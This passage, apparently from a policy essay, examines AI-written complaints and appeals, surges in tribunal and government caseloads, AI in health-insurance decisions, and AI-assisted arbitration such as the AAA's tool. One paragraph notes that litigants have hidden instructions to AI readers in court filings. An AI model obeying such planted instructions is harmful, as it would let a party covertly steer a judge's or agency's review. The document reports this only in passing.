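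There is little public evidence that other benefits agencies use generative AI this way. The consultancy Resultant advertises a Google-based tool that drafts decision letters for appeals referees, but its description doesn't name any agency that uses it. Canada's Social Security Tribunal has ruled out the practice, and its members do not use AI to analyse evidence or make decisions, according to *The Social Security Tribunal's use of AI*. No benefits agency has publicly documented the routine use of an LLM to draft internal reconsiderations, so Ms Pritchard's reply still goes somewhat beyond the public record.

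### Individual and systemic challenges

Ms Pritchard's complaint is an individual challenge, because it concerns only whether the agency was right about her. A systemic challenge disputes the method used for many decisions and aims to correct all of them, including decisions about people who never complained. It usually needs evidence from many cases, and someone with the money and patience to pursue it. The Robodebt class action covered about 648,000 people, and their law firm agreed to be paid only if it won.

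Australia has since tried to use individual appeals to identify systemic faults. Under the reforms Kyrou describes, the new tribunal must publish decisions that contain significant conclusions of law, and its president must tell ministers and agencies about systemic problems. The president can also send a case to a senior panel, and most tribunal members must take the panel's decisions into account in similar cases. The tribunal can compel an agency to attend. These changes address most of what went wrong after Carney's ruling, but Kyrou acknowledges that an agency can still avoid a panel decision by settling with the claimant.

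The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) also recommended that agencies open their business rules and algorithms to independent experts, who could find a fault like averaging before anyone had to appeal. The government accepted all the commission's recommendations, at least in principle. The Administrative Review Council, a revived oversight body, was drafting a report on social security in early 2026, according to its *Meeting of ARC 13 February 2026* (2026).

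AI advocates might find such faults sooner, because one system can help thousands of people with similar problems. Suppose an advice charity's AI advocate writes letters for 20 people with debts caused by Ms Pritchard's employer. The charity could see that all 20 had the same employer and disputed the same four months. If 20 advisers in different towns each handled one case, they might each think it was an ordinary mix-up over payslips.

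There is no public record of an AI advocate exposing a systemic fault in this way. A chatbot does not normally compare one user's conversation with another's, so someone would have to collect the cases and get permission to use sensitive financial data. Advice charities already have a reason to do that, but a company that runs a general chatbot may not.

In Australia, the government's own lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging was inconsistent with the law, and critics had made the problems public by early 2017, so finding the fault was not the main obstacle there either. An AI advocate would have been more useful for finding someone like Amato and preparing her case for court. It might even have delayed that case by giving good advice, since most individuals were best advised to find their payslips and get the debt recalculated. In the Netherlands, a chatbot that stated the law accurately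 before October 2019 would have told many parents that they were likely to lose.

Michigan is the best example of a fault that an agency could have detected early, just by counting the appeals it lost. The agency lost 92 per cent of appeals against its fraud findings. If an agency normally loses three appeals in ten, the chance of it losing at least nine of the next ten through bad luck is about 1 in 7,000. Michigan's agency could therefore have had strong evidence of a fault after a few dozen cases.

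Agencies can do this more easily than any advocate because they hold all the complaints, rulings and underlying records. An LLM could read 13,000 tribunal decisions a year and list those that reject the agency's method. Robodebt's history suggests the list should also go to someone outside the agency, such as an ombudsman, with the power to suspend debt collection while a court decides whether the method is lawful.

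## AI-written complaints and appeals in practice

The manager of Robodebt's appeals branch said the branch was already receiving more tribunal decisions than its staff could read. Chatbots now make it much easier to write the complaints and appeals that lead to such decisions, and public bodies in several countries report receiving more and longer ones. These bodies seldom know how much of this material AI wrote, so their figures are better evidence that complaints and appeals have increased than that AI caused the increase.

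### Agentic flooding

The widest survey is *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, by Schmitz, Hammond and Chan. They define agentic flooding as an increase in the number or complexity of requests, caused by AI agents, that is sudden and substantially strains a government service. They count ordinary chatbots as agents. With an LLM's help, they considered 2,288 services in 12 countries and found 84 likely cases across 11 of those countries. For each case, they required a plausible way for AI to make requests easier, evidence that the requests had changed, and an official or reputable outside source that attributed the change to AI.

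Officials made that attribution in 58 cases, and only outside sources such as the press made it in the other 26. Requests became more complex in 76 cases, more numerous in 50, and both in 42. In 87 per cent of cases, people used an LLM to write the text and handled the rest of the process themselves. Some German social courts, which hear disputes about benefits, largely attribute a 55 per cent rise in their caseload in 2025 to AI-generated claims. Some of the letters ran to more than 4,000 pages.

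Schmitz and colleagues accept that their method cannot show that AI caused any of these surges, or how large its effect was. Only 25 of the 84 cases have figures for volume, and some of the increases began before ChatGPT's release in 2022. They argue that any other explanation would require officials in many places to have made the same mistake independently. But officials read the same news stories about AI, so they could easily make the same mistake. AI is also easier to notice than most other causes. A caseworker may recognise a chatbot's style in a letter, but can't tell from it whether something else contributed, such as the closure of a local advice centre.

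### Tribunals and complaints bodies

Claims to Britain's employment tribunals rose by 39 per cent in a year, according to Scottish Legal News' *AI submissions blamed for 39 per cent rise in Employment Tribunal claims*. The backlog of individual claims grew by 55 per cent to 64,000 in the year to March 2026, partly because the tribunals dealt with cases more slowly. Danielle Parsons, an employment lawyer, blames years of under-resourcing and says that some claims may not be heard until 2030 or later.

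EconoTimes' *Employment Judges Say AI May Complicate Claims as UK Reports Savings* (2026) reports that individual claims from April to June 2026 were 28 per cent higher than a year earlier, and that about 70,000 were open at the end of June. The judges described the evidence that AI was helping to make claims more complex as anecdotal.

The best evidence that AI matters comes from interim relief, a little-known remedy that can require an employer to keep paying a dismissed worker until the case is heard. The employment tribunals' two presidents said they used to receive about 20 applications a year, and that most offices now receive about that many each month. Scottish Legal News puts the increase at more than a hundredfold. Dismissals cannot have risen nearly that much, so more people must be learning about the remedy, probably from chatbots. *UK employment tribunals tighten interim relief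 rules amid AI-driven surge in claims* (Dino, 2026) reports that the tribunals issued guidance in June 2026 reinforcing the high bar for granting it.

In the United States, complaints to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) rose from 3.2 million in 2024 to 6.6 million in 2025. The bureau blamed abuse by credit repair firms and social media influencers (Berry, *CFPB makes changes to complaint portal, citing abuse*, 2026). These firms may well use AI, but companies were submitting claims in bulk from templates long before chatbots. The bureau changed its complaint process in June 2026, after a surge in complaints about credit reports (PYMNTS, *CFPB Revises Complaint Portal After Credit Reporting Surge*, 2026).

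In August the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) announced that it would stop publishing people's descriptions of their complaints because they were one-sided (Berry's *CFPB will no longer publish consumer complaint narratives* (2026)). Without those descriptions, outside researchers will find it much harder to estimate how many complaints AI wrote.

Complaints about housing have also increased. The UK's Housing Ombudsman reported that more residents brought it complaints in 2025–26, and that more landlords were resolving problems appropriately before they reached it (Preddy, 2026, *Housing Ombudsman's Annual Complaints Review finds landlords resolving more issues*). Both can be true if more people are complaining overall. Complaints to The Property Ombudsman, a separate body, were more than 50 per cent higher in the first half of 2026 than in the same period of 2024. *Property complaints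 surge 50% as AI reshapes disputes* (Loc, 2026) lists AI as one cause, alongside housing reform and greater awareness of consumer rights. An employment lawyer in Ireland suggested, with similar caution, that AI may be contributing to workplace complaints (The Irish Times, 2026, *AI tools make it ‘quicker and easier’ to submit worker grievance claims*).

Applications for judicial review are rising, even though bringing a claim takes more money and effort than writing to an ombudsman. *Rising Caseloads in Judicial Review* (Guy and Tomlinson, 2026) reports 2,630 applications in England and Wales in the first half of 2026, compared with 3,647 in the whole of 2025. At that rate, the 2026 total would be 5,260, or 44 per cent more than in 2025. (The paper gives 36 per cent, apparently because it divides the increase by the average of the two years' totals.) Mr Justice Chamberlain, the judge in charge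 of the court that hears these cases, suspects that people without lawyers are using AI to file claims.

Guy and Tomlinson treat this as a theory to test. They point out that judicial review caseloads rise and fall for many reasons, and that the recent increase looks less dramatic compared with the mid-2010s. They suggest that if AI is producing poor claims, one would expect judges to be refusing a larger share at the permission stage, where a court filters out claims that are not arguable.

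### Long documents and weak arguments

Jessica Bass, a lawyer quoted in Scottish Legal News, says AI-generated employment claims can run to hundreds of pages, some of them repetitive or irrelevant. The other side then has to work out which points need an answer. The tribunals' presidents think AI has probably also caused a rise in applications for reconsideration and in inflated compensation claims.

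In September 2026, three judges of Florida's Fourth District Court of Appeal complained of "AI slop" in a family lawyer's filings. They called one motion frivolous and said that "an AI supercomputer would struggle to find meaning in some of the prose". They warned that such filings could overwhelm busy courts, and that the other side bears the delay and expense. The lawyer denies using AI to write court documents (Wilkins, 2026, *Judges Warn That AI-Generated Lawslop Is Getting So Bad*). People wrote long, confused motions before chatbots existed, so a judge who identifies AI by its style will sometimes be wrong.

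A fluent submission can also hide how little its sender understands, and a tribunal that decided the case on paper would miss this. In one case, a woman claimed that her employer had dismissed her for raising concerns about mouldy cheese. Her written submissions, apparently produced with ChatGPT, mostly addressed the right issues, but her oral arguments were vague. Employment Judge Adkinson had "a strong feeling" that she did not understand her claim, according to the Law Gazette.

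A person who brings a strong claim can also file a weak application. A claimant known as CX won £53,782.86 for discrimination and harassment from the Secretary of State for Justice, then asked the tribunal to reconsider the award. The judge thought AI had written the 47 pages of supporting documents, and refused the application because it had no reasonable prospect of success (Law Gazette). Before AI, the work of preparing such an application might have deterred someone who had already won.

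By October 2026, a barrister's tracker listed 100 suspected or confirmed UK cases involving hallucinated authorities (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*). This count cannot give an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings were AI-assisted. It also leaves out accurate AI-assisted filings, which are likely to go unnoticed because a judge who receives a clear, accurate letter has no reason to ask who wrote it or to mention AI in the ruling.

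### Claims that people would not otherwise have made

Two social housing tenants in their seventies who could not afford lawyers used AI legal software to successfully appeal a possession order that would have let their housing association take back their home (Inside Housing's *Two residents in their 70s use AI to successfully appeal possession order*). Their appeal was well founded, and without the software they might still have made it alone or with a charity's help, but people facing eviction without a lawyer often give up.

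Tribunals don't object to AI help in itself. didlaw's *Did the use of ChatGPT AI to draft a witness statement* describes a case in which an employer asked the tribunal to reopen a judgment because the claimant had used ChatGPT to draft a witness statement. The tribunal refused because the employer had already had ample opportunity to test the evidence, and the important question was whether the facts in the statement were true.

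Beyond such cases, the evidence that AI leads people to make valid new claims is indirect. AI reduces the work of learning the rules and completing the forms, and some of the stress of dealing with officials. Earlier technology that did this also increased demand. After Boston introduced an app for requesting city services, requests rose by 33 per cent, according to *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*. The additional requests were presumably about problems that already existed.

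The same paper notes that the UK's Department for Work and Pensions bases its budgets on how many eligible people have claimed in the past. If AI helps the rest to claim, the department will need more money, even if every new claim is correct. Benefits would then be reaching the people Parliament intended them for, though a finance ministry might call the increase in claims a flood.

More people can win even as the success rate falls, so a falling rate would not prove that AI was doing more harm than good. Suppose a tribunal used to receive 1,000 claims a year, of which 100 succeeded. If claims rise by 39 per cent and only 8 per cent now succeed, 111 people win instead of 100, but the tribunal has 379 more losing claims to deal with. Fewer people would win than before only if the success rate fell below about 7.2 per cent. Likewise, a lower permission rate in judicial review would show that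 weak claims had grown faster than good ones, but there could still be more good ones.

### Health insurance in the United States

American health insurers often require doctors to get approval before giving a treatment, which is called prior authorization. They also review claims afterward. Insurers, doctors and patients all use AI in disputes over these decisions, which makes health insurance the clearest case of AI on both sides.

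KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026) reports that 84 per cent of 93 insurers surveyed in 16 states used AI or machine learning for some purpose. Of these insurers, 37 per cent used it for prior authorization and 44 per cent for deciding claims, according to *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making* (Mello, Trotsyuk and colleagues, 2026). The tools often assess whether a patient meets the requirements, recommend a decision and write the letter. Fewer than a quarter of insurers tell doctors when they have used AI.

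AI can draft an appeal letter from a patient's records, the plan's terms and clinical guidelines. Sheer Health, one of several companies in this market, has an app that connects to a patient's insurance account and answers questions about bills. The answers, which come from both AI and people, are free, but patients pay if they want the company to challenge a denial (Vollers, 2025, *AI vs. AI*). Some vendors sell to both insurers and doctors, which raises the problem of both sides in a dispute relying on the same supplier.

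Patients appeal only a small share of denials, partly because they find the insurer's letters hard to understand, but they usually win when they do appeal. Mello and colleagues report that in Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of the public insurance for older people, insurers partly or fully reversed nearly 82 per cent of the prior authorization denials that people appealed in 2023.

The 82 per cent figure covers only denials that patients appealed, so it does not show what share of all denials were wrong. Suppose an insurer denies 1,000 requests, patients appeal 100 of them, and 82 of the appeals succeed. If the other 900 patients did not appeal because they knew the insurer was right, only 82 of the 1,000 denials were wrong. If the insurer was wrong as often in those 900 cases as in the appealed ones, 820 were wrong. An insurer or regulator could narrow this range by reviewing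 a random sample of denials that nobody appealed. In Michigan's unemployment system, failing to appeal turned out not to indicate guilt.

Some reversals also have an innocent explanation. If a doctor leaves out a test result, the insurer may reasonably refuse the request, then approve it on appeal once the result is attached. AI could check the first request for missing documents, so that nobody needs to appeal.

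Either way, making appeals easier to write looks much more useful in health insurance than in the employment tribunals. An extra appeal with even half the usual chance of success would still win about two times in five. But AI also makes each review cheaper for the insurer, and Mello and colleagues describe the fear that insurers will deny or delay more care as a result. Ill patients may give up after a second refusal even if a chatbot could write a third letter.

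They also describe how some tools could make old mistakes permanent. These tools use an insurer's past behavior to predict which appeals will succeed. If an insurer has always wrongly refused a certain scan, the tool will recommend that doctors not appeal, and the insurer will have even less reason to change.

#### Success rates from companies and from independent sources

A company that sells appeal letters has an incentive to advertise how many of its customers win. But the figure is hard to interpret without knowing which cases the company accepted, whether it counts partial wins, and what happened to customers who never reported back. It also needs to be compared with the usual success rate for the same type of plan. An 80 per cent success rate would be slightly worse than usual for Medicare Advantage appeals, but a real achievement for a type of plan in which most appeals fail.

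There is little independent evidence on these tools. Mello and colleagues say concrete evidence of how widely insurers and doctors use them, and how well they work, "remains scarce". The 82 per cent figure covers appeals of every kind, so it does not show how well AI-written letters work. A fair test would offer the tool to a randomly chosen half of patients with new denials and compare how many in each half eventually got their treatment. The comparison should include patients who never appealed, since the tool's main benefit may be getting more people to appeal.

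#### Laws that require a clinician

Several states now require a licensed health professional to make any denial based on medical need. In Illinois, the professional must be a "clinical peer", and an automated process cannot make the decision alone. Alabama requires insurers that use AI for prior authorization to base decisions on the patient's own clinical history, Utah requires them to disclose their use of AI, and Texas lets its insurance commissioner inspect the systems at any time. A federal rule requires a health professional to review Medicare Advantage denials based on medical need.

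These laws have large gaps. According to KFF, nearly all of them concern decisions about medical need, so they may not cover a refusal made because the plan excludes a treatment. They also generally do not protect people in plans that private employers fund themselves. Federal law governs those plans, which cover most workers with insurance through their job. The Trump administration has also proposed that Congress override state AI laws it considers cumbersome while keeping general consumer protections.

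Even where a law applies, the clinician may do little more than sign. Mello and colleagues worry that an AI summary biases reviewers toward a particular answer, and that insurers press reviewers to follow the AI's recommendations. They want insurers to attest that AI handles only straightforward approvals, and that a professional assesses complex requests without seeing an AI-selected summary or a recommended denial. Insurers would lose some of the time that AI saves, but the proposal is consistent with the experiments in which people caught more errors when they did not see the machine's conclusion.

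Patients with private insurance can also ask for an external review by an independent body. This is probably more useful to them than a second review by the same insurer, because the new reviewer has no stake in the first decision. An AI tool could help most here by telling patients that they have this right.

### How institutions respond and whom they exclude

Governments had explicitly responded to AI in 56 per cent of the cases that Schmitz and colleagues collected. They introduced their own AI tools in 21 cases, made requests harder to submit in 14, and made small changes to the service's design in 13. Making requests harder to submit is the fastest option, and Schmitz and colleagues expect it to work in most cases. But it tends to keep out poorer people and those who struggle with technology.

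| Response | Whom it would exclude |
|---|---|
| Fees | People with no money to spare, and anyone whose claim is worth less than the fee |
| Orders to pay the other side's costs | People with a good but uncertain case who could not pay if they lost |
| Word or page limits | People with complicated cases, and those who write without help and find it hard to be brief |
| Templates and fixed forms | People whose problem does not fit any of the boxes |
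| A duty to verify sources | People who cannot find or understand the law that their chatbot cites |
| Identity checks and limits on the number of claims | People without the right documents, and those with several genuine disputes |
| Appointments in person | Carers, disabled people and those who live far away |
| AI summaries | People whose case depends on an unusual detail |
| AI-drafted replies | People whose evidence contradicts the records on file |

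Fees have the best-documented history. Between 2013 and 2017, employment tribunals charged up to £1,200 for a claim that went to a hearing, and claims fell by roughly two-thirds. In *R (UNISON) v Lord Chancellor* (2017), the UK Supreme Court found the fees unlawful because they prevented access to justice. The share of claims that succeeded had fallen, so the fees had not mainly deterred weak cases. Australia has considered bringing back fees for freedom of information requests after a wave of AI-written ones. Charging someone like Ms Pritchard to apply for a benefit would be illegal in many places.

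*UK judges urged to apply costs regime to limit AI slop litigation* (So, 2026) describes a call for judges to use costs orders against poor AI-written cases. It reports the former lord chancellor Robert Buckland as saying that AI changed the "economics of litigation". Costs orders are better targeted than a fee, because a judge can look at how the person behaved before deciding whether to penalise them. But an unknown bill may frighten a cautious person with a sound claim more than a reckless person with a bad one.

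The people who submit overlong AI-written documents can also meet a word limit most easily, because a chatbot can cut 40 pages to four in seconds. Someone who writes without AI, perhaps in a second language, has to do the cutting alone. Word limits still help readers, and a tribunal could reduce the unfairness by allowing more space on request.

A form can be fairer than a blank page if its designers have thought about how decisions go wrong. If the only questions on the benefits agency's form had been whether Ms Pritchard had declared her earnings and whether she could afford to repay, she would have made much the same complaint as in her first letter. A question about whether the employer's figures matched her payslips would have led her to the duplicates.

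A duty to verify makes the person who files a document responsible for checking it, which is reasonable for lawyers. English judges already recognise that few people without lawyers can check what a chatbot tells them. A tribunal could ask these people to confirm only the facts, and check the citations itself. In December 2026, an American judge addressed the software directly by including instructions to "any AI agent reading this order" in an opinion (Reason's *Judge's Opinion Gives Instructions to "Any AI Agent Reading This Order"* (2026)). The judge did this openly, whereas litigants have hidden such instructions in their filings.

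Doing nothing also excludes people, because a worker who must wait until 2030 for a hearing may give up or run out of money first. Justice Susan Griffin of British Columbia's Court of Appeal said that AI had created access-to-justice problems and that courts "cannot provide an unlimited audience" to AI filings (Mach, 2026, *Courts ‘cannot provide an unlimited audience’ to AI filings*). Many UK public bodies have had no extra money to handle the additional complaints, according to TechRadar's *‘Everyone's got a free lawyer’*, so using AI to read and answer them will look attractive.

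The effect of AI summaries and replies is harder to see than that of a fee because they turn nobody away. If Ms Pritchard sent a second letter with her payslips on page six, and the summary mentioned only hardship and honesty, the official would decide without knowing about the duplicates. The agency could send her the summary before the official decides and ask whether anything is missing. It could also ask everyone for the one document that best supports their case. This is easy for people who have such a document and harder for those who are guessing, so it should discourage weak complaints more than strong ones. The agency would have to make an exception when somebody else holds the evidence, or it would repeat Robodebt's demand for five-year-old payslips.

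## Online dispute resolution and AI arbitration

Some dispute services expected huge numbers of small claims from the start, so they designed their procedures around software. Online dispute resolution usually has three stages: the parties negotiate, then a neutral person or program helps them settle (mediation), and any cases still unsettled get a ruling.

Negotiation is the easiest stage to automate. In blind bidding, each side enters a secret figure, and the software settles the case if the figures are close enough. For example, if figures within 10 per cent of each other settle at the midpoint, a customer who would accept £950 and a builder who would pay £900 settle at £925, without anyone having to decide who was right. In mediation, a program can suggest terms that worked in similar cases or reword an angry message. A ruling is harder to automate because someone or something has to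 find the facts and apply a rule, and the loser hasn't agreed to the result.

### eBay and British Columbia

eBay was the first company to do this on a very large scale. Its system handled about 60 million disputes a year between buyers and sellers, and software resolved around 90 per cent of them without eBay's staff, according to Colin Rule, who used to run it. A buyer picks the problem from a list, such as a parcel that never came, and the seller has a few days to refund, replace or reply. If they can't agree, either can ask eBay to decide. A tracking record that shows delivery will normally win the case for the seller.

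This works because most of the disputes depend on one or two facts and eBay can refund the buyer itself. The 90 per cent includes people who settled and people who gave up, so it is weak evidence of accuracy. If the courier scanned the parcel at the wrong house, eBay's record is as wrong as Ms Pritchard's payroll file. The loser can appeal within 30 days and send new evidence, such as a letter from the courier, but the appeal goes to eBay.

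British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, a public body, uses the same stages. It opened in 2016 for disputes in shared buildings, added small claims of up to C$5,000 in 2017, and now receives several thousand applications a year. People start with the Solution Explorer, a free questionnaire that provides legal information and template letters. It follows rules that people wrote and is not an LLM. The parties can then negotiate, a case manager tries to help them settle, and a tribunal member decides whatever is left, usually on written submissions.

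The tribunal's best-known case shows how a cheap procedure lets people pursue claims that hardly anyone would hire a lawyer for. Air Canada's chatbot had wrongly told Jake Moffatt that travellers could claim a bereavement discount after their trip. The airline refused the refund and suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. In February 2024 the tribunal rejected that argument and awarded Moffatt C$812.02, including C$125 in fees.

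At first, the loser of a small claim could object and have a fresh hearing in the Provincial Court. The province has since removed that route, so the loser now has to ask the British Columbia Supreme Court for judicial review, which is narrower and normally has to be sought within 60 days. That could easily cost more than a C$800 claim is worth. The change would matter much more if the tribunal let an LLM draft its rulings than it does while a person decides every contested case.

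### China's internet courts

China opened an internet court in Hangzhou in 2017 and two more in Beijing and Guangzhou in 2018. The three courts hear disputes over online shopping, online loans and copyright, and the parties can do everything from filing to the hearing online. By the end of October 2019, they had accepted 118,764 cases and finished 88,401, taking 38 days on average, according to a white paper by the Supreme People's Court.

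The white paper also reported that the parties accepted 98 per cent of first rulings without appeal. Nearly all the rulings may have been right, or few people may have thought an appeal over a small purchase was worth the trouble. In Michigan, the people who did not appeal turned out to have been wronged about as often as those who did. The loser can usually appeal to a higher court, which can review the facts as well as the law, but rulings under China's small-claims procedure are final.

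Chinese courts also use AI to help draft judgments. In 2024 the Shenzhen Intermediate People's Court introduced an LLM-based system that assists judges from filing to the draft ruling. Under a December 2022 opinion of the Supreme People's Court, AI may not decide cases in place of a judge, judges may use its output only as a reference, and users can stop using it at any time. These rules are sensible, but a judge who signs a draft without reading it still formally complies with the ban on AI deciding cases. Figures on how often judges change the drafts would show how well the rules work.

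### Platform complaints under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act lets people contest a platform's decision to remove a post, suspend an account or restrict a seller. Under Article 20, the platform must accept complaints free of charge for at least six months after the decision. The original decision can be fully automated, but qualified staff must supervise how complaints are decided, and the platform may not decide them "solely on the basis of automated means". Small companies are generally exempt from these requirements.

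Article 20 of the Digital Services Act is broader than Article 22 of the GDPR in one respect, because users do not have to show that the decision had a legal or similarly significant effect. But the word "solely" causes the same difficulty in both. A moderator who approves hundreds of AI-drafted replies an hour might be enough to keep those decisions from counting as "solely" automated.

Article 21 lets users take the dispute to an independent body that a national regulator has certified. The user picks the body and pays little or nothing. The platform pays the body's fees, and a user who loses does not have to reimburse the platform unless they clearly acted in bad faith. The body should normally decide within 90 days. Article 21 has no equivalent of the ban on purely automated decisions, so a user who contests a decision by a platform's AI could have the next ruling drafted by the outside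 body's AI.

In the first half of 2025, these bodies reviewed more than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok and overturned the platform's decision in 52 per cent of the cases they closed, according to the European Commission. That is a tiny number for services with hundreds of millions of European users.

The 52 per cent isn't the platforms' error rate either. People probably bring their stronger cases, and some users win by default. Appeals Centre Europe, one of the bodies, rules for the user if the platform doesn't supply the disputed content. Users also choose which body hears their dispute, so a body known for siding with them could attract more cases and earn more fees, even though the Act forbids linking a body's pay to the outcome of a case.

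Platforms must deal with the bodies in good faith but do not have to follow their rulings. If a platform carried out half of the rulings against it, a 52 per cent reversal rate would change the result in 26 of every 100 closed cases. Article 24 requires platforms to publish the share of rulings they carried out, and someone deciding whether to complain should look at that figure before the reversal rate.

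Users who lose before an outside body can still go to court because its rulings are non-binding, so a bad ruling does less harm than a bad arbitration award. But suing over a deleted post is unrealistic for most people, and they will depend on the platform's willingness to comply.

### How the AAA's AI arbitrator works

In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association (AAA) launched what Mayer Brown (2025) called the first AI arbitrator for use by a major arbitral institution. The AAA built it with QuantumBlack, McKinsey's AI arm, and trained it on more than 1,500 construction awards and expert-labelled examples, according to the AAA's *AAA-ICDR® to Launch AI-Native Arbitrator, Transforming Dispute Resolution* (2025). The arbitrator runs on OpenAI's models, according to Briefly's *All rise for JudgeGPT*, so a party that prepares its case with ChatGPT uses the same company's models as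 the tribunal.

The American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator began with two-party construction disputes that an arbitrator could decide on documents alone. Both parties have to agree to use it, according to *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025). The table follows the description in the association's *AI Arbitrator*.

| Stage | What the AI does | What people do |
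|---|---|---|
| Submissions | Summarises each side's claims, exhibits and legal authorities | The parties confirm or correct the summaries |
| Case summary | Writes an account of the case, the main issues and a timeline | The parties comment, and the arbitrator reads their comments |
| Analysis | Identifies and analyses the key issues | The arbitrator edits and gives feedback; the parties do not see the analysis |
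| Award | Drafts an award with brief reasons | The arbitrator approves, edits or rewrites it; the parties see only the final version |

Letting the parties check the summaries improves on most AI-assisted decisions. If Ms Pritchard's agency had allowed this, she could have pointed out that its summary left out her payslips. The AAA's president, Bridget McCormack, a former chief justice of Michigan, said in The Verge's *The surprising case for AI judges* that she had initially undervalued this step, which she sees as a way to make people feel heard.

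But the parties can correct only the AI's account of their submissions, not the conclusions it draws from them. Suppose a builder's contract allows extra payment for "unforeseen ground conditions", and the AI's analysis treats a flooded trench as foreseeable because it rained that month. The builder might be able to show that a burst water main caused the flood, but won't learn that the cause matters until the award arrives. The AAA could let both sides comment on the analysis before the AI drafts an award. That would add a few days, and the losing side would probably reargue everything, but a page limit would keep that under control.

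The human arbitrator also has limited means of finding a missing fact, because the American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026) allow the AI and the arbitrator to consider only what the parties have submitted. The AI selects the arbitrator from the AAA's national list. The rules do not specify how it chooses, although a party can object to an arbitrator on grounds such as bias, and the AAA will then replace that person. An institution that lets software choose its own reviewer should at least publish the criteria, because a system that learned to select quick arbitrators might end up selecting those who make the fewest changes.

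The AAA's website and rules differ slightly on who decides. The website says the AI does not make case decisions on its own and a human always decides. Under the rules, both parties consent to the AI making "a preliminary decision", which the human reviews, revises as needed and finalises. The rules seem to describe the process more accurately, since the arbitrator receives a complete draft with a winner and a sum of money. In *AI Arbitration*, Gorer (2026) warns that arbitrators could gradually become reviewers of an algorithm's output instead of independent decision-makers.

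### Caseload, speed and accuracy

The AAA administers more than half a million cases a year, but The Verge reported in February 2026 that its AI arbitrator had just one case. Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026) reports that the tool had not issued an award by March, partly because both sides have to agree to use it. McCormack had said that requests were flooding in. Both accounts could be true, because one party may want to use the tool and the other may refuse.

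The same problem helped to end the EU's online dispute platform, which closed in July 2025. Consumers could file complaints there, but the trader had to agree to take part. Traders agreed in only about 2 per cent of cases, or around 200 a year across the EU. Once a dispute has started, the side that expects to lose has little reason to agree to a faster procedure.

The AAA has since opened the tool to commercial cases that two parties can argue on paper. It handles only claims for money, and the AAA hopes to extend it eventually to consumer and employment disputes, according to Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026).

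The AAA says on its website that "early results" show cases finishing 20 to 25 per cent faster and costing at least 35 per cent less. These figures look more like forecasts, because Law360 (2025) published almost the same ones in December as savings the AAA expected, months before the tool could have issued an award. The AAA also told Bloomberg that cases could take 30 to 45 days instead of 60 to 75, a cut of 40 to 50 per cent if the ends of the two ranges correspond.

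The rules allow a case to take much longer than 30 to 45 days. The respondent has 10 business days to answer, and the claimant's evidence, the respondent's evidence and the claimant's reply can take another 10 each. The award is due five business days after the parties' deadline for commenting on the summaries. These periods total 45 business days, or nine weeks, not counting time for comments, extensions or a counterclaim. The parties could finish in 30 to 45 days only by filing early.

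There is even less information on accuracy. According to the American Arbitration Association's *Practical Exposure to AI* (2026), a presentation to a United Nations trade law body, the AAA tested the tool on completed cases before launch and monitors the edits that arbitrators make. Its benchmark is "human parity" rather than perfection. That is a fair standard, but the AAA hasn't published the test results or the share of drafts that arbitrators change. Agreement with past awards would also be an incomplete test, because a model that learned from AAA arbitrators could reach parity by repeating their mistakes. Gorer points out that most awards are confidential, so outsiders can't check whether the training cases favoured one side of the industry.

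The American Arbitration Association (AAA) has been more open about software faults. Its *Release Notes* from July 2026 list a bug that let arbitrators move on to the sums in an award before giving the required feedback on the key issues. Another let the system use its analysis of an issue before the analysis was complete. The AAA fixed both. It also warned that a page summarising the case might wrongly show that the claimant had not submitted a position statement. An arbitrator who relied on the summary instead of opening the files might miss the error and rule against the claimant without reading their argument.

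### Rulings without a person

Binding arbitration by AI alone remains rare. The American start-up behind Arbitrus has marketed an LLM as the arbitrator, and private companies can automate decisions about refunds or accounts without calling them arbitration. Courts have been more cautious. In 2019 journalists reported that Estonia was building a "robot judge" for small claims, but its justice ministry later said it had no such project.

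The AAA offers nonbinding AI rulings that no human reviews. Its Resolution Simulator, announced in March 2026, uses the AI arbitrator's reasoning to predict an outcome from one party's submission. This could save people from bringing hopeless claims, but it could also let a company test its arguments on something very close to the AI arbitrator. The AAA could reduce the company's advantage by limiting simulations per dispute and giving both sides the same number.

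It is unclear whether American courts would enforce a binding award that an AI made alone. The Federal Arbitration Act of 1925 requires courts to enforce arbitration agreements according to their terms, and this might cover an agreement to let an AI decide. Amy Schmitz, a law professor at Ohio State University, told Bloomberg that enforcement was questionable unless a human signs off on the award. In the EU, an AI arbitrator would probably count as high-risk under the AI Act.

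California's bill SB 574 goes further than requiring a signature. It prohibits arbitrators from delegating "any part of their decisionmaking process" to generative AI, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 574 (Umberg)* (2026). The state senate passed it 39 to 0, and the AAA opposed it. Reed Smith concluded that an earlier version would keep the AAA's tool out of arbitrations based in California. That seems right, since a preliminary decision is part of a decision-making process even if a person can rewrite it.

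The ban on delegation was still in SB 574 as the bill neared enactment, according to Farella Braun + Martel's *SB 574 Advances*. Law360's *Newsom Signs New AI Worker Protections, Atty Limits* reports that on 30 September 2026 the governor signed a group of AI laws that included limits on AI in legal practice. SB 574 was probably among them. By July, the AAA had stopped offering binding AI-led arbitration in California, though it still allowed non-binding cases there.

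The law could face a challenge. David Horton, a law professor at the University of California, Davis, told Bloomberg that a state ban on AI in arbitration might conflict with the federal act, which overrides state rules that interfere with the basic features of arbitration. If two construction firms want AI to draft a quick decision and a human to sign it, the ban doesn't clearly protect anyone. The argument for it is much stronger when one party is a consumer who never noticed the arbitration clause.

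### What the parties give up

The main argument that succeeded in *ARIHQ v Santé Québec* was that the parties had chosen a person to decide. Parties who use the AAA's tool have agreed that an AI will decide first, so the loser can't object simply because an AI did.

The loser can still argue that the human review never really happened. Albert Bates and Zach Torres-Fowler, two arbitration lawyers writing in Law360, expect challenges to concern disclosure, due process and whether the arbitrator exercised independent judgment. But the AAA's rules make a lack of independent judgment very hard to prove. The parties agree not to call the arbitrator or any AAA employee to testify. They never see the draft, so they cannot compare it with the award, and the AAA decides which case documents are too confidential to release.

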